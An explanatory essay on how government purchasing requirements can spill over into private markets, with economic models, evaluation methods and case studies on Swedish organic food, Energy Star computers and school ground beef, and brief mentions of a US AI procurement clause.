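# When Government Purchasing Requirements Spread to Private Markets: The Economic Evidence and What It Implies for Frontier AI

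## How can a rule for government purchases affect private buyers?

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines public procurement in *Public procurement* as the purchase of goods, services and works by governments and state-owned enterprises. *Size of public procurement* puts it at 12.7% of GDP across OECD members in 2023, or about 30% of all government spending. Health accounts for the largest share (29.7%), compared with 9.9% for defence. Regional and local bodies do 62.5% of the buying.

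A purchasing requirement is a condition that a product or supplier must meet before a particular buyer will buy. Many government requirements concern only quality or delivery, but others serve a policy aim, such as lower pollution, better access for disabled people or stronger computer security. The US federal government, the largest customer in the world according to *It's not easy being green* (2026), has standard contract clauses for energy-efficient products, products made from plants and products with recovered material. Some governments use a softer version, in which they accept a higher price for the favoured product or reserve a quota for it.

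A government purchasing requirement binds only companies that want to sell to the government, whereas a regulation binds every seller. Under the US defence department's cybersecurity rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (Federal Register, 2024), officials may not award or extend a contract if the bidder lacks a current passing assessment at the level the contract requires, but the bidder can still sell to everybody else. The economists Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel argue in *LEED Adopters*, an early draft of their work on green buildings, that government purchases amount to only 10 to 15% of GDP in most developed countries, so a green purchasing rule will do little compared with a blanket regulation unless it also influences the other 85 to 90%.

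A city council might decide to buy only paper containing recycled fibre for its offices, schools and libraries. A local law firm could still buy any paper it likes. But if the council's orders lead the firm's usual supplier to stock recycled paper at a better price, and the firm switches, the requirement has spread. Spread, or spillover, is a change in what private customers buy, or in what sellers offer them, caused by a requirement that binds only another buyer.

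Discussions of procurement often cover the effect on suppliers but not on their private customers. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), for instance, argues that US procurement standards influence commercial suppliers who seek lucrative government contracts. They surely do, but whether those suppliers' other customers get anything different depends on how the requirement spreads beyond government purchases.

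### Routes of spread

Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, sort the possibilities by whether they work on the sellers or on the private buyers.

The most familiar route is through lower production costs. In an invented example, a paper mill pays $1 million a year for the machinery that cleans old fibre, plus $20 for every box it makes. If private customers want 50,000 boxes a year, the average box costs the mill $1,000,000 / 50,000 + $20 = $40. If public offices order another 50,000, the machinery cost is spread over twice as many boxes and the average drops to $30. In general the average cost is F/q + c, where F is the fixed cost, q the quantity and c the cost of each further unit, so the gain is large when F is large and q is still small. Costs also fall with experience, since a mill that has made more boxes usually wastes less on the next one. Simcoe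 and Toffel give the example of military technologies, many of which needed expensive initial research and reached prices civilians could afford only because armed forces bought in volume.

A mill with no competitors could keep the saving instead of lowering its prices. But when the fixed cost of entering a market is high relative to the market's size, a government order can make it worthwhile for a second or third supplier to enter, and competition then lowers prices for everyone. If a purchasing rule works this way, a testable prediction is that it will have a larger effect in smaller places, because a big city already has enough private demand to support several suppliers. In the very smallest places, though, even the government's order may not be enough to attract a new supplier. Competition for government orders can also improve the product. Simcoe and Toffel cite a suggestion that a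 federal preference for computers with the Energy Star label, which marks energy-efficient equipment, led to more innovation in energy-efficient electronics.

Lack of coordination, rather than price, can also keep private buyers from adopting a standard. Architects may see no point in learning a new green building standard until developers ask for it, while developers avoid the standard because they cannot find architects who know it. Both would gain if they moved together, but either risks wasting its investment by moving alone. This situation involves network effects, meaning that a product or standard becomes more valuable as more people, or more makers of complementary goods, use it. Video games are the textbook case, since players want the console with the most games and game studios write for the console with the most players. Economists call the resulting deadlock "excess inertia",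 a term Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner coined in 1986. A government can break the deadlock by committing to one standard. Its orders guarantee work for architects who learn the standard, and private developers can then hire those architects.

Buyers and suppliers often settle on a certification, which is a formal statement by the supplier or a third party that a product or firm meets a published standard. The US Department of Agriculture created its organic certification programme partly because farmers and shoppers faced a confusing number of private organic labels and could not converge on one. That was a labelling programme and not a purchase, but a large buyer could have a similar effect by naming one label in its contracts. This can work only before the market has settled on a standard, because after that the government has no deadlock to break.

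Private buyers may also learn from the government's choice. The law firm cannot tell by looking at paper how much recycled fibre it contains, and may trust a label more once the council relies on it. Simcoe and Toffel expect this effect to be strongest for little-known products. They distinguish it from moral suasion, in which buyers learn no new facts but come to care more about the government's aim, especially if they already sympathised with it. If either effect drives the spread, the response should be stronger where residents already care about the environment.

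A flow-down clause obliges a government contractor to impose a government requirement on its subcontractors, so the requirement spreads by contract, without any change in prices or opinions. The defence cybersecurity rule passes its certification requirements to subcontractors at every tier if they process, store or transmit the protected government information. The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency of the US government, now also uses a flow-down clause for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. As MeriTalk reported in *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contractors must pass the applicable requirements to firms that handle government data as part of those systems, with some exceptions.

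How far such a clause reaches depends on its wording. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the June draft of the GSA clause tied the duties to a subcontractor's role, while the final text ties them to the handling of government data. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia had argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Such a clause can bind firms that never dealt with the government directly, and the OECD likewise notes that policy aims can pass down through supply chains. But a subcontractor's private customers notice a difference only if it applies the requirement to its whole business instead of keeping its government work separate.

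### How private buying can move the other way

A purchasing requirement can also reduce private purchases of the product it favours. The best-known way is crowding out, in which government demand raises the price and private buyers buy less. If the mills can make more recycled paper only by paying more for scarce old fibre, the council's orders push the price up, and the law firm goes back to ordinary paper. Marron (1997), in *Buying Green*, showed that the effect depends on production costs. Private buyers offset part of the policy when the cost of each extra unit rises with output, and may reinforce it when there are large economies of scale. He also warned that a green purchasing policy changes the total amount produced as well as the green share of it, and in some circumstances the extra production does more environmental harm than the greener mix prevents.

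There is little evidence of crowding out in green purchasing. Simcoe and Toffel looked for clear cases and found none. The closest was green electricity, where supply seems hard to expand and subsidies have mainly paid for marketing the more expensive power to households rather than for new plants. *Growth by Intervention* (2026), a study of Hungarian construction since 2010, describes state demand driving up prices in a sector that could not expand to meet it, with favoured firms collecting the gains, but this concerns the volume of state spending, not the conditions attached to it.

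A sharp cutoff can also lower average quality. Suppose two mills of equal size make paper, one with 60% recycled fibre and the other with 10%, and the council counts any paper with at least 30% as green. The second mill improves to 30% to win the council's orders. The first gets no credit for exceeding 30%, so it may cut back to that level. If it does, the average recycled content falls from 35% to 30%, even though twice as much paper qualifies and private purchases of "green" paper may well rise. Private demand may also gather just above the cutoff, as Simcoe and Toffel suggested in their draft. A pass mark in a security or safety requirement could likewise lead a supplier to do less than it otherwise would have.

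Many real rules draw such lines. In 2005, Irvine, California, required its new public buildings above 5,000 square feet to be certified under LEED, a points-based green building standard. Santa Cruz set no minimum size that year but required silver, the next level of certification. The placement of the line matters most when the industry chose it. Simcoe and Toffel note that firms sometimes write voluntary standards to head off stricter regulation, and conclude that governments should sometimes avoid naming a private standard in their purchasing rules.

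Finally, people may feel that the public sector is already doing enough for a cause and stop paying extra for it themselves. Simcoe and Toffel list this as a theoretical possibility. It is the hardest of the three to observe because it does not show up in prices or product specifications.

### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Suppose recycled paper made up 10% of private purchases in the council's city before its rule and 18% three years later. Some or all of that 8-point rise might have happened without the rule. A nationwide fall in the price of recycled paper would have raised private purchases, and so would growing public concern about waste, which may also be why the council passed the rule. Similarly, the Californian cities that adopted green building rules were, on average, larger, richer, better educated and more environmentally minded than the rest, so private developers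 there might have built green anyway.

Expected regulation is a subtler common cause of changes in both markets. When a council tightens the rules for its own purchases, private firms may expect it to regulate them next, and some will comply early, either to be ready or to persuade the council that regulation is unnecessary. This was a real concern in California, where a statewide green building policy took effect in August 2009. Simcoe and Toffel ended their data in 2008 partly because regulation of private building was increasing. A buyer with no power to legislate cannot produce the same response.

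Researchers deal with these problems by estimating what would have happened without the rule. One method uses matched controls, which are cities or firms not subject to a policy, chosen because they resemble those that are. To find them, a researcher can sort cities into cells by characteristics such as population and environmental preferences, then keep only the cells that contain both cities with the rule and cities without it. Sorting on more characteristics makes the matched cities more alike but leaves fewer of them, so the researcher has to strike a balance. Researchers can check the match by comparing the two groups on characteristics not used in the matching. However, matching cannot correct for differences that nobody measured.

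Difference-in-differences removes some of those. The researcher compares the change in the cities with the rule with the change in the control cities over the same period. If private purchases of recycled paper rose from 10% to 18% in the cities with the rule and from 10% to 15% in the controls, the estimate is (18 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 3 points. This removes any fixed difference between the groups and any trend they share. The method still assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. Researchers test this by checking whether they moved in parallel earlier, but the test can mislead because public debate before a vote may lead suppliers to change before the rule exists. If the rule's effects spread to the control cities, private purchases rise there too and the estimate is too low.

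Instrumental variables help when two things affect each other. More sellers of recycled paper may bring more private buyers, and more buyers certainly bring more sellers, so seeing both rise together does not show how strong either effect is. The researcher therefore looks for an instrument, an outside event that directly shifts only one of them. A purchasing rule in a city forty miles away might work. Suppliers cover a wide area, so the distant rule could bring more of them within reach of the law firm without giving the firm any other reason to change its paper. If private purchases rise where distant rules have increased the supply, the extra supply is probably the cause. Simcoe and Toffel used this method for architects and builders. It is valid only if the distant rule affects the private buyer through suppliers alone, which the data cannot fully confirm.

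Few studies of procurement meet these standards. The *Rapid evidence review* by What Works Growth, which grades evaluations of local economic policy, found 26 evaluations worth including, 16 of which reached at least level 3 on its robustness scale. Only three of the 26 covered the adoption of green practices. A Swedish study measured the organic food that municipalities bought, and a German one looked at the products of firms that had won green contracts. Only the third, by Simcoe and Toffel, measured what private parties did when the rule did not apply to them.

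## Does the public buyer need a large share of the market?

Governments often justify purchasing requirements by the size of their budgets. *Stimulating green production through the public procurement of final products* (Jörgensen 2021) cites a Swedish government report that called green purchasing a potentially vital policy tool because public spending is so large. This reasoning seems to imply that a requirement spreads when the government is a big customer and has little effect when it is a small one.

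Whether private buyers respond to government purchases by buying less of a product or more depends, as Marron argued in 1997, on how the product's cost changes as output grows. A short calculation shows that the government's share of the market affects the size of this response but not its direction.

### How private buyers respond to a larger government order

Supply elasticity, Es, is the percentage by which output changes when the price rises by 1%. Private demand elasticity, Ed, is the percentage by which private buyers cut their purchases in response to the same rise. Let s be the government's share of the product's sales before it buys more, Q be total sales, and G be the government's extra order.

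If the extra order raises the price by a fraction p, producers make Es × p × Q more units. Private buyers, who account for (1 − s) of the market, buy Ed × p × (1 − s) × Q fewer. The extra output must equal the government's extra order minus what private buyers give up:

Es × p × Q = G − Ed × p × (1 − s) × Q

Solving for the price rise gives p = G / (Q × (Es + (1 − s)Ed)). Total output rises by Es × p × Q, so each extra unit that the government buys raises total output by

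Es / (Es + (1 − s)Ed)

Suppose mills sell 100,000 boxes of recycled paper a year at $30 each, and public offices buy 10,000 of them, so s = 0.1. Let Es = 1 and Ed = 1.5. If the offices order 100 more boxes, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.9 × 1.5) = 1 / 2.35, or about 0.43. Total output rises by about 43 boxes. The price rises by about a cent, so private buyers buy about 57 fewer boxes. This crowding out cancels more than half of the order's direct effect.

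The result depends on the two elasticities. Ed is high if the law firm and other private customers are just as happy with ordinary paper. The total rises by 27 boxes at Ed = 3 and by 69 at Ed = 0.5. Supply elasticity usually grows with time, because mills need time to find more old fibre or install machinery. If Es is only 0.1 in the first months, the council's 100 extra boxes add 7 to total output, and almost all the rest are boxes that private customers would otherwise have bought.

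If costs fall as output grows, Es is negative, because a larger output goes with a lower price. In the earlier cost example, at 100,000 boxes a year, machinery makes up $10 of the paper mill's $30 average cost, or a third. If competition keeps the price equal to average cost, output has to grow by 3% to lower the price by 1%, so Es = −3. In general, for a producer with this kind of cost, Es is −1 divided by the fixed cost's share of average cost.

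With Es = −3 and everything else as before, the formula gives −3 / (−3 + 1.35), or about 1.82. The council's 100 extra boxes raise total output by about 182, of which private buyers buy 82. The first 100 boxes spread the machinery cost over more boxes and lower the price by one cent. At that price private buyers buy 45 more boxes, which lowers the price by almost another half cent, and then private buyers buy 20 more. Each round is 45% as large as the one before, so the total is 100 / (1 − 0.45), or about 182.

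The formula works only if each round is smaller than the last. If the machinery made up half of the average cost, the total would rise by about 308 boxes. If it made up more than about three quarters, each round would be larger than the last, and a small order could set off growth that stops only when costs level off or the market runs out of buyers. A modest government order could therefore matter most for products with very high fixed costs and price-sensitive customers.

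The table shows how total output changes when the government orders 100 more units, for different starting shares and with Ed = 1.5 throughout.

| Government's share before the order | Rise in total output if costs rise (Es = 1) | Rise in total output if costs fall (Es = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 198 |
| 10% | 43 | 182 |
| 26% | 47 | 159 |
| 50% | 57 | 133 |
| 90% | 87 | 105 |

Government purchases crowd out private buyers in every row of the middle column and spread to them in every row of the last column. As the government's share grows, both figures move smoothly towards 100, because fewer private buyers are left to respond. Crowding out does not turn into spread at any share.

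Size still matters. A government that buys a quarter of all paper and switches to recycled paper adds far more units than one that buys a hundredth, so its total effect on private buyers is larger, in either direction. Elasticities also describe small changes near the starting point. A very large order could make old fibre scarce, so that mills' costs, which fell at first, begin to rise.

### How large government shares are

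Marron (2004), in *Greener Public Purchasing as an Environmental Policy Instrument*, estimated the government share of US spending in each product category. Simcoe and Toffel cite the estimate for "maintenance and repair construction", which is 26% for federal, state and local governments combined, the highest share after munitions. In their early draft, they split the figure into 21.4% for state and local governments and 4.9% for the federal government, using official data from 2002.

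A footnote in the same draft attributes to Marron the broader claim that government accounts for less than 20% of spending in *all* non-defence categories. This contradicts the construction figure, even if the levels of government are counted separately, because state and local governments alone account for more than 20% of construction spending. The weaker claim that *most* non-defence categories are below 20% would fit both statements, since construction has the highest government share of those categories. The data are more than two decades old and cover only the United States.

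The public buyer's share also depends on how broadly one defines the product. According to *Smarter Procurement*, by the Washington think tank Third Way, all levels of US government together account for 42% of spending on concrete for construction. A broader category such as construction materials would hide this by averaging concrete with products that governments seldom buy.

A requirement can also raise the government's share of a market by concentrating its purchases on a small part of that market. According to Jörgensen's figures for Sweden in 2019, public bodies bought organic food worth 3.6 billion kronor, or 39% of their food purchases, so they spent about 9.2 billion on food. Shops sold 19.3 billion kronor of organic food, or 7.4% of their food sales, which implies total food sales of about 261 billion. If we leave out restaurants and other channels, public bodies bought roughly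 3% of the country's food but 16% of its organic food. Public buyers took as much as a third of the dairy company Arla's organic output.

This second number is the relevant one, because the share in the formula is the share of the favoured product. A government can be a minor customer for paper and the main customer for a new kind of recycled paper. It can also buy a great deal of furniture but have little influence on green furniture if it rarely asks for it. *It's not easy being green*, the study of US federal contracts, found a green clause in only 1.1% of them, or 3.4% by value.

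### Organic food in Sweden

Sweden's organic food policy is a long-running test of a public buyer with a moderate market share. In 2006 the government set a goal that 25% of the food bought by public bodies should be organic by the end of 2010, to help bring 20% of farmland under organic cultivation. The goal did not bind the municipalities and counties that buy most public food, but many adopted it or set stricter goals of their own. The government expected larger public orders to encourage private buying too, by lowering the cost of processing and marketing, widening the choice of organic food in shops and setting an example for households. In 2017 it raised the goals to 60% of public food and 30% of farmland by 2030.

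*How Green Public Procurement can drive conversion of farmland* (Lindström, Lundberg and Marklund, 2020) uses data on municipalities' organic purchases, land use and farm subsidies from 2003 to 2016. It finds that the 2006 policy was associated with a significant increase in organic farmland, and that subsidies paid directly to farmers also had a significant effect. *The public sector can contribute to increased organic food production* (Tunberg, 2021) summarises the doctoral thesis that contains this study and concludes that green procurement can contribute to more organic production.

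The finding may depend on the statistical method. An earlier conference paper on the same policy, listed on IAES's page *Per-Olov Marklund, PhD*, covered the same years with a different method. That 2018 paper concluded that subsidies explained the growth in organic land and public food purchases did not. The published article's method makes different assumptions about the errors in the data. If the choice of method can reverse the answer, the effect of public purchases is probably small compared with other influences on farmland, or hard to separate from them.

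Jörgensen used national sales figures for 2004 to 2019 and allowed two years for farmers to respond, since land takes about that long to qualify as organic. A 10% rise in organic food consumption was associated with a 3.2% rise in organic farmland, compared with the 4% Lindström and colleagues had estimated. These figures measure how farmland responds to consumption, so they cannot be used as Es, which measures how output responds to price.

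Imports explain much of this weak response. Bananas are the best-selling organic product in Sweden, and buying more of them does not convert Swedish farmland to organic production. The share of organic consumption that could have come from Swedish land fell from 74% to 58% over the period. When Jörgensen counted only the main farm products, such as meat, dairy and grain, the estimated response rose to 4.3%, and after corrections for food prices and growing harvests it reached 7.6%. Jörgensen describes this last estimate as statistically indistinguishable from a full 10% response, but the reported p-value of 0.007 would normally indicate that the two differ. With only 14 annual observations, none of these estimates is precise.

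Swedish farmers also receive only part of the premium that consumers pay for organic food. Jörgensen estimated that in 2018 buyers of organic food in Sweden paid 5.26 billion kronor more than they would have paid for conventional food. Swedish farmers received 1.06 billion of this, or 20%, and the rest went to foreign producers, processors and shops. An earlier report by the same research centre, AgriFood (2012), concluded that paying farmers directly was a more efficient way to reach a farming goal than setting goals for public food purchases.

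The biggest problem for the question of spread, though, is that these studies measured farmland and not the policy's effect on household purchases. If school kitchens order more organic milk and farmers convert just enough land to supply it, organic farmland grows even though no household has changed its shopping. Farmland could grow even while private purchases fell. In the paper example with rising costs, total output rose by 43 boxes while private buyers bought 57 fewer.

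National sales figures cannot fill this gap, because public and shop sales of organic food grew almost perfectly together (a correlation of 0.98). Public purchases may have encouraged households to buy organic food, or both may have responded to the same enthusiasm for it. Jörgensen tested whether organic farmland grew more when public buyers accounted for a larger share of consumption, and found weak support that faded in the analysis of the main farm products.

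There are some signs that public purchases temporarily crowd out private ones. Organic consumption more than doubled between 2013 and 2016, but organic farmland grew by only 2.7%, and the organic farmers' association reported considerable shortages. Jörgensen suggests that this crowding out may happen when demand grows faster than farmers expected. Hanna Lindström's thesis, *Food for Thought*, used weekly shop data from 2011 to 2017 and found that demand for organic milk was relatively sensitive to price, even though organic milk cost only a little more than conventional milk. High price sensitivity makes crowding out worse when supply is tight, but it would also make private purchases rise more if larger public orders ever lowered the price.

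Jörgensen's earlier work suggests that larger public orders do not necessarily make the cartons on supermarket shelves cheaper, because public kitchens and households want different package sizes. Economies of scale help private buyers only in the steps of production that both products share.

### What US agencies pay for green products

If a purchasing requirement raises costs, it should first raise the price the government pays. *It's not easy being green* compared about 5.8 million competitively awarded US federal contracts from 2007 to 2024. Contracts with a green clause cost 43% more than others after basic adjustments for agency, state, date, product category and the type of business eligible to bid. The gap fell to 30% with tighter adjustments, and to 18% when it compared only contracts within the same agency, state and product category and also adjusted for monthly changes in each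 product category and state.

Even the 18% may be too low, because agencies have some choice over when to ask for green products and may do so mostly where the extra cost is small. The study corrected for this with an instrument, which used the mix of products an agency bought in a state and the national trend for each product to predict how green its purchases there would be. For example, if an agency buys a lot of office furniture, its purchases should become greener in a year when furniture contracts across the country do. With this method, the estimated premium was 185%, ten times the most cautious estimate.

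The larger figure may be too high. The method assumes that national green trends affect an agency's spending only by making its purchases greener. If products that were turning green also became more expensive for other reasons, or agencies bought more of them, the estimated green premium would include that extra spending.

A more basic limitation of all the estimates is that they use the total value of a contract when it is signed, not the price per unit. A contract for 200 green chairs would appear to carry a 100% premium over one for 100 ordinary chairs at the same price each. The study finds that the premium grows when all of an agency's contracts in a state and year are added together, which suggests that green products come in smaller orders. This evidence makes bulk buying a less likely explanation for the premium, but it doesn't replace data on unit prices.

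The premium also shrinks with experience. The first green contract for a given combination of agency, product and state cost 20.7% more than a comparable contract. Later ones cost 5.7% more on average, and the gap disappeared after roughly ten purchases. According to the study, this suggests that much of the premium pays for one-time investments.

This is encouraging for spread to private markets if suppliers are learning. A mill that learns to clean old fibre cheaply can also sell cheaper recycled paper to a law firm. But the agency's officials may be learning instead, for example to write clearer specifications and spend less time on corrections, which doesn't help private customers. Selection could also produce the same pattern without any learning. Agencies that found green products expensive may have stopped buying them, so those that made a tenth purchase would be the ones that had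 found them cheap. These explanations can't be distinguished using the study because it has no data on what private customers paid.

### Whether any threshold has been shown

No study discussed here has found a market share above which a government requirement spreads or below which it fails. Simcoe and Toffel studied construction, where the government's share is unusually high, and they caution against applying their results to products for which it is small. But they also give two other reasons to expect a private response in construction: green buildings directly benefit their owners, and the building standard was still new. Because all three conditions held in this one market, the effect of the government's share can't be separated from the effects of the other two. In Sweden, public bodies bought between 8% and 18% of organic food, depending on the year, but nobody has isolated the effect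 on private purchases.

To find a threshold, researchers would need to compare similar requirements across many products or places with different government shares and check whether the private response jumps at a particular share. The 20% figure is a rough description of where most product categories lie, not the result of such a comparison.

There are good reasons to expect thresholds in the absolute size of the order, as distinct from its share of the market. Suppose a new mill must spend $1 million a year on machinery and $20 on each box of recycled paper, which sells for $40. The mill breaks even at 1,000,000 / (40 − 20) = 50,000 boxes a year. If the government guarantees an order of that size, the mill can enter the market and then compete for private customers. That order would be half of all sales in a market of 100,000 boxes but only 5% in a market of a million, so a small share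 of a large market can be enough to bring in a new supplier.

By the same reasoning, governments' share of frontier AI developers' revenue, estimated later, should matter less by itself than how the money compares with the costs a requirement imposes. For a supplier already in the market, those costs include keeping the government's product separate from everybody else's.

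## When do suppliers make a separate version for the government?

A supplier that sells to both public and private customers can respond to a purchasing requirement in three ways. It can convert its whole line, so that every customer gets the product the government asked for. It can offer a separate government version, made or run only for public customers, and leave its commercial product unchanged. Or it can stop selling to the government. The product that private customers buy changes only if the supplier converts its whole line.

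### Comparing the costs

Suppose a paper mill sells N boxes a year to private customers, and the government starts to require recycled fibre in the boxes it buys. The fibre adds c dollars to the cost of each box, and private customers will pay b dollars more for a box that contains it. If the mill converts its whole line, it loses c − b dollars on each private box, or N(c − b) a year. If it makes a separate government version instead, it pays a fixed cost of F dollars a year for machine changeovers, extra storage and separate records.

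The mill has to put the fibre into the government's own boxes whether it converts or separates, so this cost doesn't affect which it chooses. The cost does reduce R, the profit on government sales. If R is smaller than both N(c − b) and F, the mill stops selling to the government, because complying would cost more than the government's business is worth.

Suppose F = $5 million, N = 1 million and b = 0, so private customers don't care about recycled fibre. If the fibre adds $3 to the cost of a box, converting costs $3 million and a separate version costs $5 million, so the mill converts. If the fibre adds $8, converting costs $8 million, so the mill makes a separate version. The mill prefers a separate version when c − b is greater than F / N, which is $5 a box here.

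| Added cost per box (c) | Extra that private buyers pay (b) | Cost of converting | Cost of a separate version | Choice if R = $6 million | Choice if R = $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $0 | $3 million | $5 million | Convert | Convert |
| $8 | $0 | $8 million | $5 million | Separate version | Stop selling |
| $8 | $6 | $2 million | $5 million | Convert | Convert |

The size of the government's order affects R but not F / N. A larger order gives the mill more reason to comply, but doesn't make converting any cheaper compared with separating unless the separate version also costs more per box. If special handling adds $2 to each government box and the fibre adds $8, the mill will convert only when the government buys more than 1.5 million boxes, since 5 + 2 × 1.5 = 8. At that point the government would account for 60% of the mill's sales.

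By contrast, if two suppliers face the same costs, the one with more private sales is more likely to make a separate version for the government and leave its private product unchanged. With a fibre cost of $3 a box, a mill that sells 2 million boxes privately would lose $6 million by converting, so it would make a separate version, whereas a mill half its size would convert.

The choice can also change over time. If experience lowers the added cost from $8 to $4, a mill that began with a separate version can save $1 million a year by converting. And b can be negative. If recycled paper jams the law firm's printer, the firm will pay less for it, so the mill may make a separate version even when the requirement adds very little to its costs.

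### Products that are hard to divide

The legal scholar Anu Bradford studied a similar choice in her work on the "Brussels effect", her name for companies' tendency to follow European Union rules everywhere, though the rules bind them only in the EU. She lists five conditions for it. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than investment capital. Finally, the company's production or conduct must be non-divisible, meaning that the company finds it better to follow one standard everywhere than different standards in different markets.

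Bradford distinguishes legal, technical and economic reasons why a company may follow one standard everywhere. Two companies can't merge in America while staying separate in Europe, so a European veto can stop the whole deal. A company may be unable to tell reliably which of its data concern Europeans. One long production run may be cheaper than two short ones, even if a manufacturer could easily run two lines. But companies can usually vary working conditions by country, since they can pay a higher minimum wage in one without raising wages in another.

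In the model, non-divisibility means that F is high compared with N(c − b). If separation is technically impossible, F is infinite, and the supplier has to convert or give up the government contract. A company that rejects an EU rule loses all its customers there, whereas the mill would lose only its public customers. A purchasing requirement therefore spreads to private markets only if the government contract is profitable enough and the product is hard to divide.

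### Energy Star computers

Personal computers in the early 1990s are the most favourable case for conversion. The US Environmental Protection Agency launched the voluntary Energy Star label in June 1992. To qualify, a computer or monitor had to drop to 30 watts or less when idle, about 70% below normal use. Energy Star's *Product Retrospective* (2012) reports that manufacturers saw lack of demand as the biggest obstacle. One company had considered low-power features for its main line, but its marketing department advised against it. So sellers, at least, thought b was close to zero. The added cost was probably small too, since the technical obstacles had eased by 1992 and laptops were already getting power-saving features to extend battery life.

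In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the standard. The order covered all federal purchases of microcomputers, monitors and associated printers after 18 October of that year (*Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*). *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (Federal Register, 1993), the text of the order, describes the government as the world's largest purchaser of computer equipment, with the capacity to "greatly accelerate the movement toward energy efficient computer equipment".

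Manufacturers seem to have converted their product lines. About a year after the order, E Magazine's *The Coming of Green Computers* counted more than 75 companies with qualifying products, "in many cases entire lines of them". By the end of 1994, more than 2,000 models qualified, including printers, and all the major manufacturers had joined the programme. BuildingGreen later put the label's share of US office equipment sales at 70 to 80%, far more than the government could have bought by itself.

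The order can't explain all of this, because the voluntary programme was already under way. *Asleep on the job*, written before manufacturers could start using the logo in June 1993, names Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment Corporation among 18 firms that had agreed to improve their products. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *May 3, 1993*, which retells a trade article from that date, mentions an estimated 70 manufacturers introducing low-power computers. Less than two weeks had passed since the order, which was too little time to design the machines in response, although some manufacturers may have anticipated the order. None of these accounts compares the computer market with a similar one that had no government order.

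Conversion also gave private customers the feature without ensuring that they used it. The original standard required computers to be able to go to sleep, and later versions also required manufacturers to ship them with the power-saving features switched on.

Complying became more expensive in 1997, when Intel released the Pentium II. Industry sources in Nextgov's *Pentium IIs noncompliant with EPA regs* (1997) said Intel had designed the chip without a power-down feature. Manufacturers could still qualify by adding software or a power strip that shut down the idle system, but this cost extra and some didn't. An anonymous federal sales contact at one vendor said that "industry and individuals don't care". If so, four years of federal buying had not persuaded private customers to value the feature.

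When c is higher and b is still zero, the model predicts that a manufacturer will make a separate compliant version or stop selling to the government. Some manufacturers did neither and sold agencies computers that failed the standard. Agencies were supposed to apply for a waiver to buy such computers, but many buyers didn't. An Air Force contract, partly exempt from the rule, offered a compliant Pentium II computer from Compaq and a non-compliant one from Micron. On an Army contract, the desktop models complied but the larger minitowers did not.

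The model excludes this outcome because it assumes that the government enforces its requirement. Suppose the paper mill earns $6 million from the government and expects to lose only a quarter of it by ignoring the fibre rule. The expected cost of ignoring the rule is then $1.5 million, less than the $3 million cost of converting or the $5 million cost of separating. Weak enforcement can therefore keep a requirement from spreading even when converting is fairly cheap.

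### Ground beef for school lunches

Ground beef is much easier than a computer design to split into government and private versions, because plants already make and test it in lots. The US Department of Agriculture buys beef for the National School Lunch Program and spent about $150 million on ground beef products in 2011. Its purchasing agency rejects any 10,000-pound lot that tests positive for Salmonella. The department's food safety regulator, which oversees all ground beef, is less strict and lets a plant pass if no more than 5 of 53 samples (9.4%) are positive.

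Ollinger, Guthrie and Bovay (2014), in *The Food Safety Performance of Ground Beef Suppliers*, used tests from 2006 to 2012 to compare plants that bid for school contracts with plants that didn't. Most of the bidders also sold beef commercially, but their commercial customers didn't get the same quality as schools. Salmonella turned up in 0.7% of samples from the beef these plants sold to schools and 1.6% of samples from their commercial beef. The commercial beef easily met the legal limit, but some of it would have failed the schools' zero-tolerance standard.

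The two figures come from different testing programmes, which may explain part of the gap. For school beef, plant operators took samples from every lot and sent them to an independent laboratory. For commercial beef, the regulator took the samples, usually less than once a year.

Ollinger and colleagues' data show no sign that school contracts improved the beef that the same plants sold commercially. The researchers raise the possibility because a plant may find it simplest to use the same cleaning and process controls for everything it makes. These plants' commercial beef met a limit one-tenth of the legal one in 55% of observations, compared with 59% for plants that sold only commercially and 78% for the beef that went to schools.

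This result doesn't rule out a small improvement. There were only 60 observations of school suppliers' commercial beef. After adjustments for plant size, age and other characteristics, that beef was 13 percentage points less likely than other plants' beef to meet a limit set at one-quarter of the legal limit, with a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The estimate is compatible with an improvement of about 6 points. The comparison group may also have been unusually clean, because some of the plants that sold only to commercial buyers supplied restaurant chains with strict standards of their own.

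A plant can treat meat for schools differently from meat for other buyers. It can clean more thoroughly before a school order, or remove the lymph glands, a likely source of Salmonella, from the meat it uses for schools. It can also test its lots and send only the clean ones to schools. Sorting lots is a cheap way to make a separate version, because the plant pays only for the tests and for handling the rejected lots.

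Sorting can make private customers worse off because it sends them more of the contaminated lots without reducing the total. If a plant makes 100 lots of beef, 4 of which contain Salmonella, and sells 50 lots to schools and 50 to commercial buyers without sorting, about 2 contaminated lots go to each market, or 4% of each market's beef. If the plant sorts perfectly, schools get none and commercial buyers get all 4, or 8% of their beef. In April 2014 the purchasing agency began requiring suppliers to report their own extra tests and said it would not allow sorting.

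It is unclear how much rejected beef reaches ordinary shoppers. John Bovay, who co-wrote the study, told Food Safety News (2018) that beef that fails the school inspection can be sold to other vendors and eventually eaten by consumers. The 2014 study describes safer uses, such as cooking the beef before sale, which kills the bacteria, or rendering it into by-products.

Only 54 of the 887 plants in the data were approved to supply the school programme, and some of those chose not to bid in a given year. *Regulation, Market Signals, and the Provision of Food Safety* (Ollinger and Rhodes, 2017) reports that 4.1% of samples from the approved plants that did not bid were positive, compared with 1.6% for the commercial beef of the plants that did. This is probably because plants with safer beef are more likely to bid, not because school contracts make a plant's commercial beef safer. Approved plants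 whose latest test results met one-quarter of the legal limit were about 29 percentage points more likely to bid, although the link was weaker for the strictest limit.

*Pass or Fail* (Ollinger and Bovay, 2018), a peer-reviewed follow-up, likewise found that plants with high productivity and good Salmonella results chose to bid. School beef was 21 to 22 percentage points more likely to meet the zero-tolerance standard than beef tested in ordinary inspections. In the model's terms, c differs between plants, and plants with a high c sell elsewhere. The requirement got schools safer beef partly by selecting suppliers that could already produce it.

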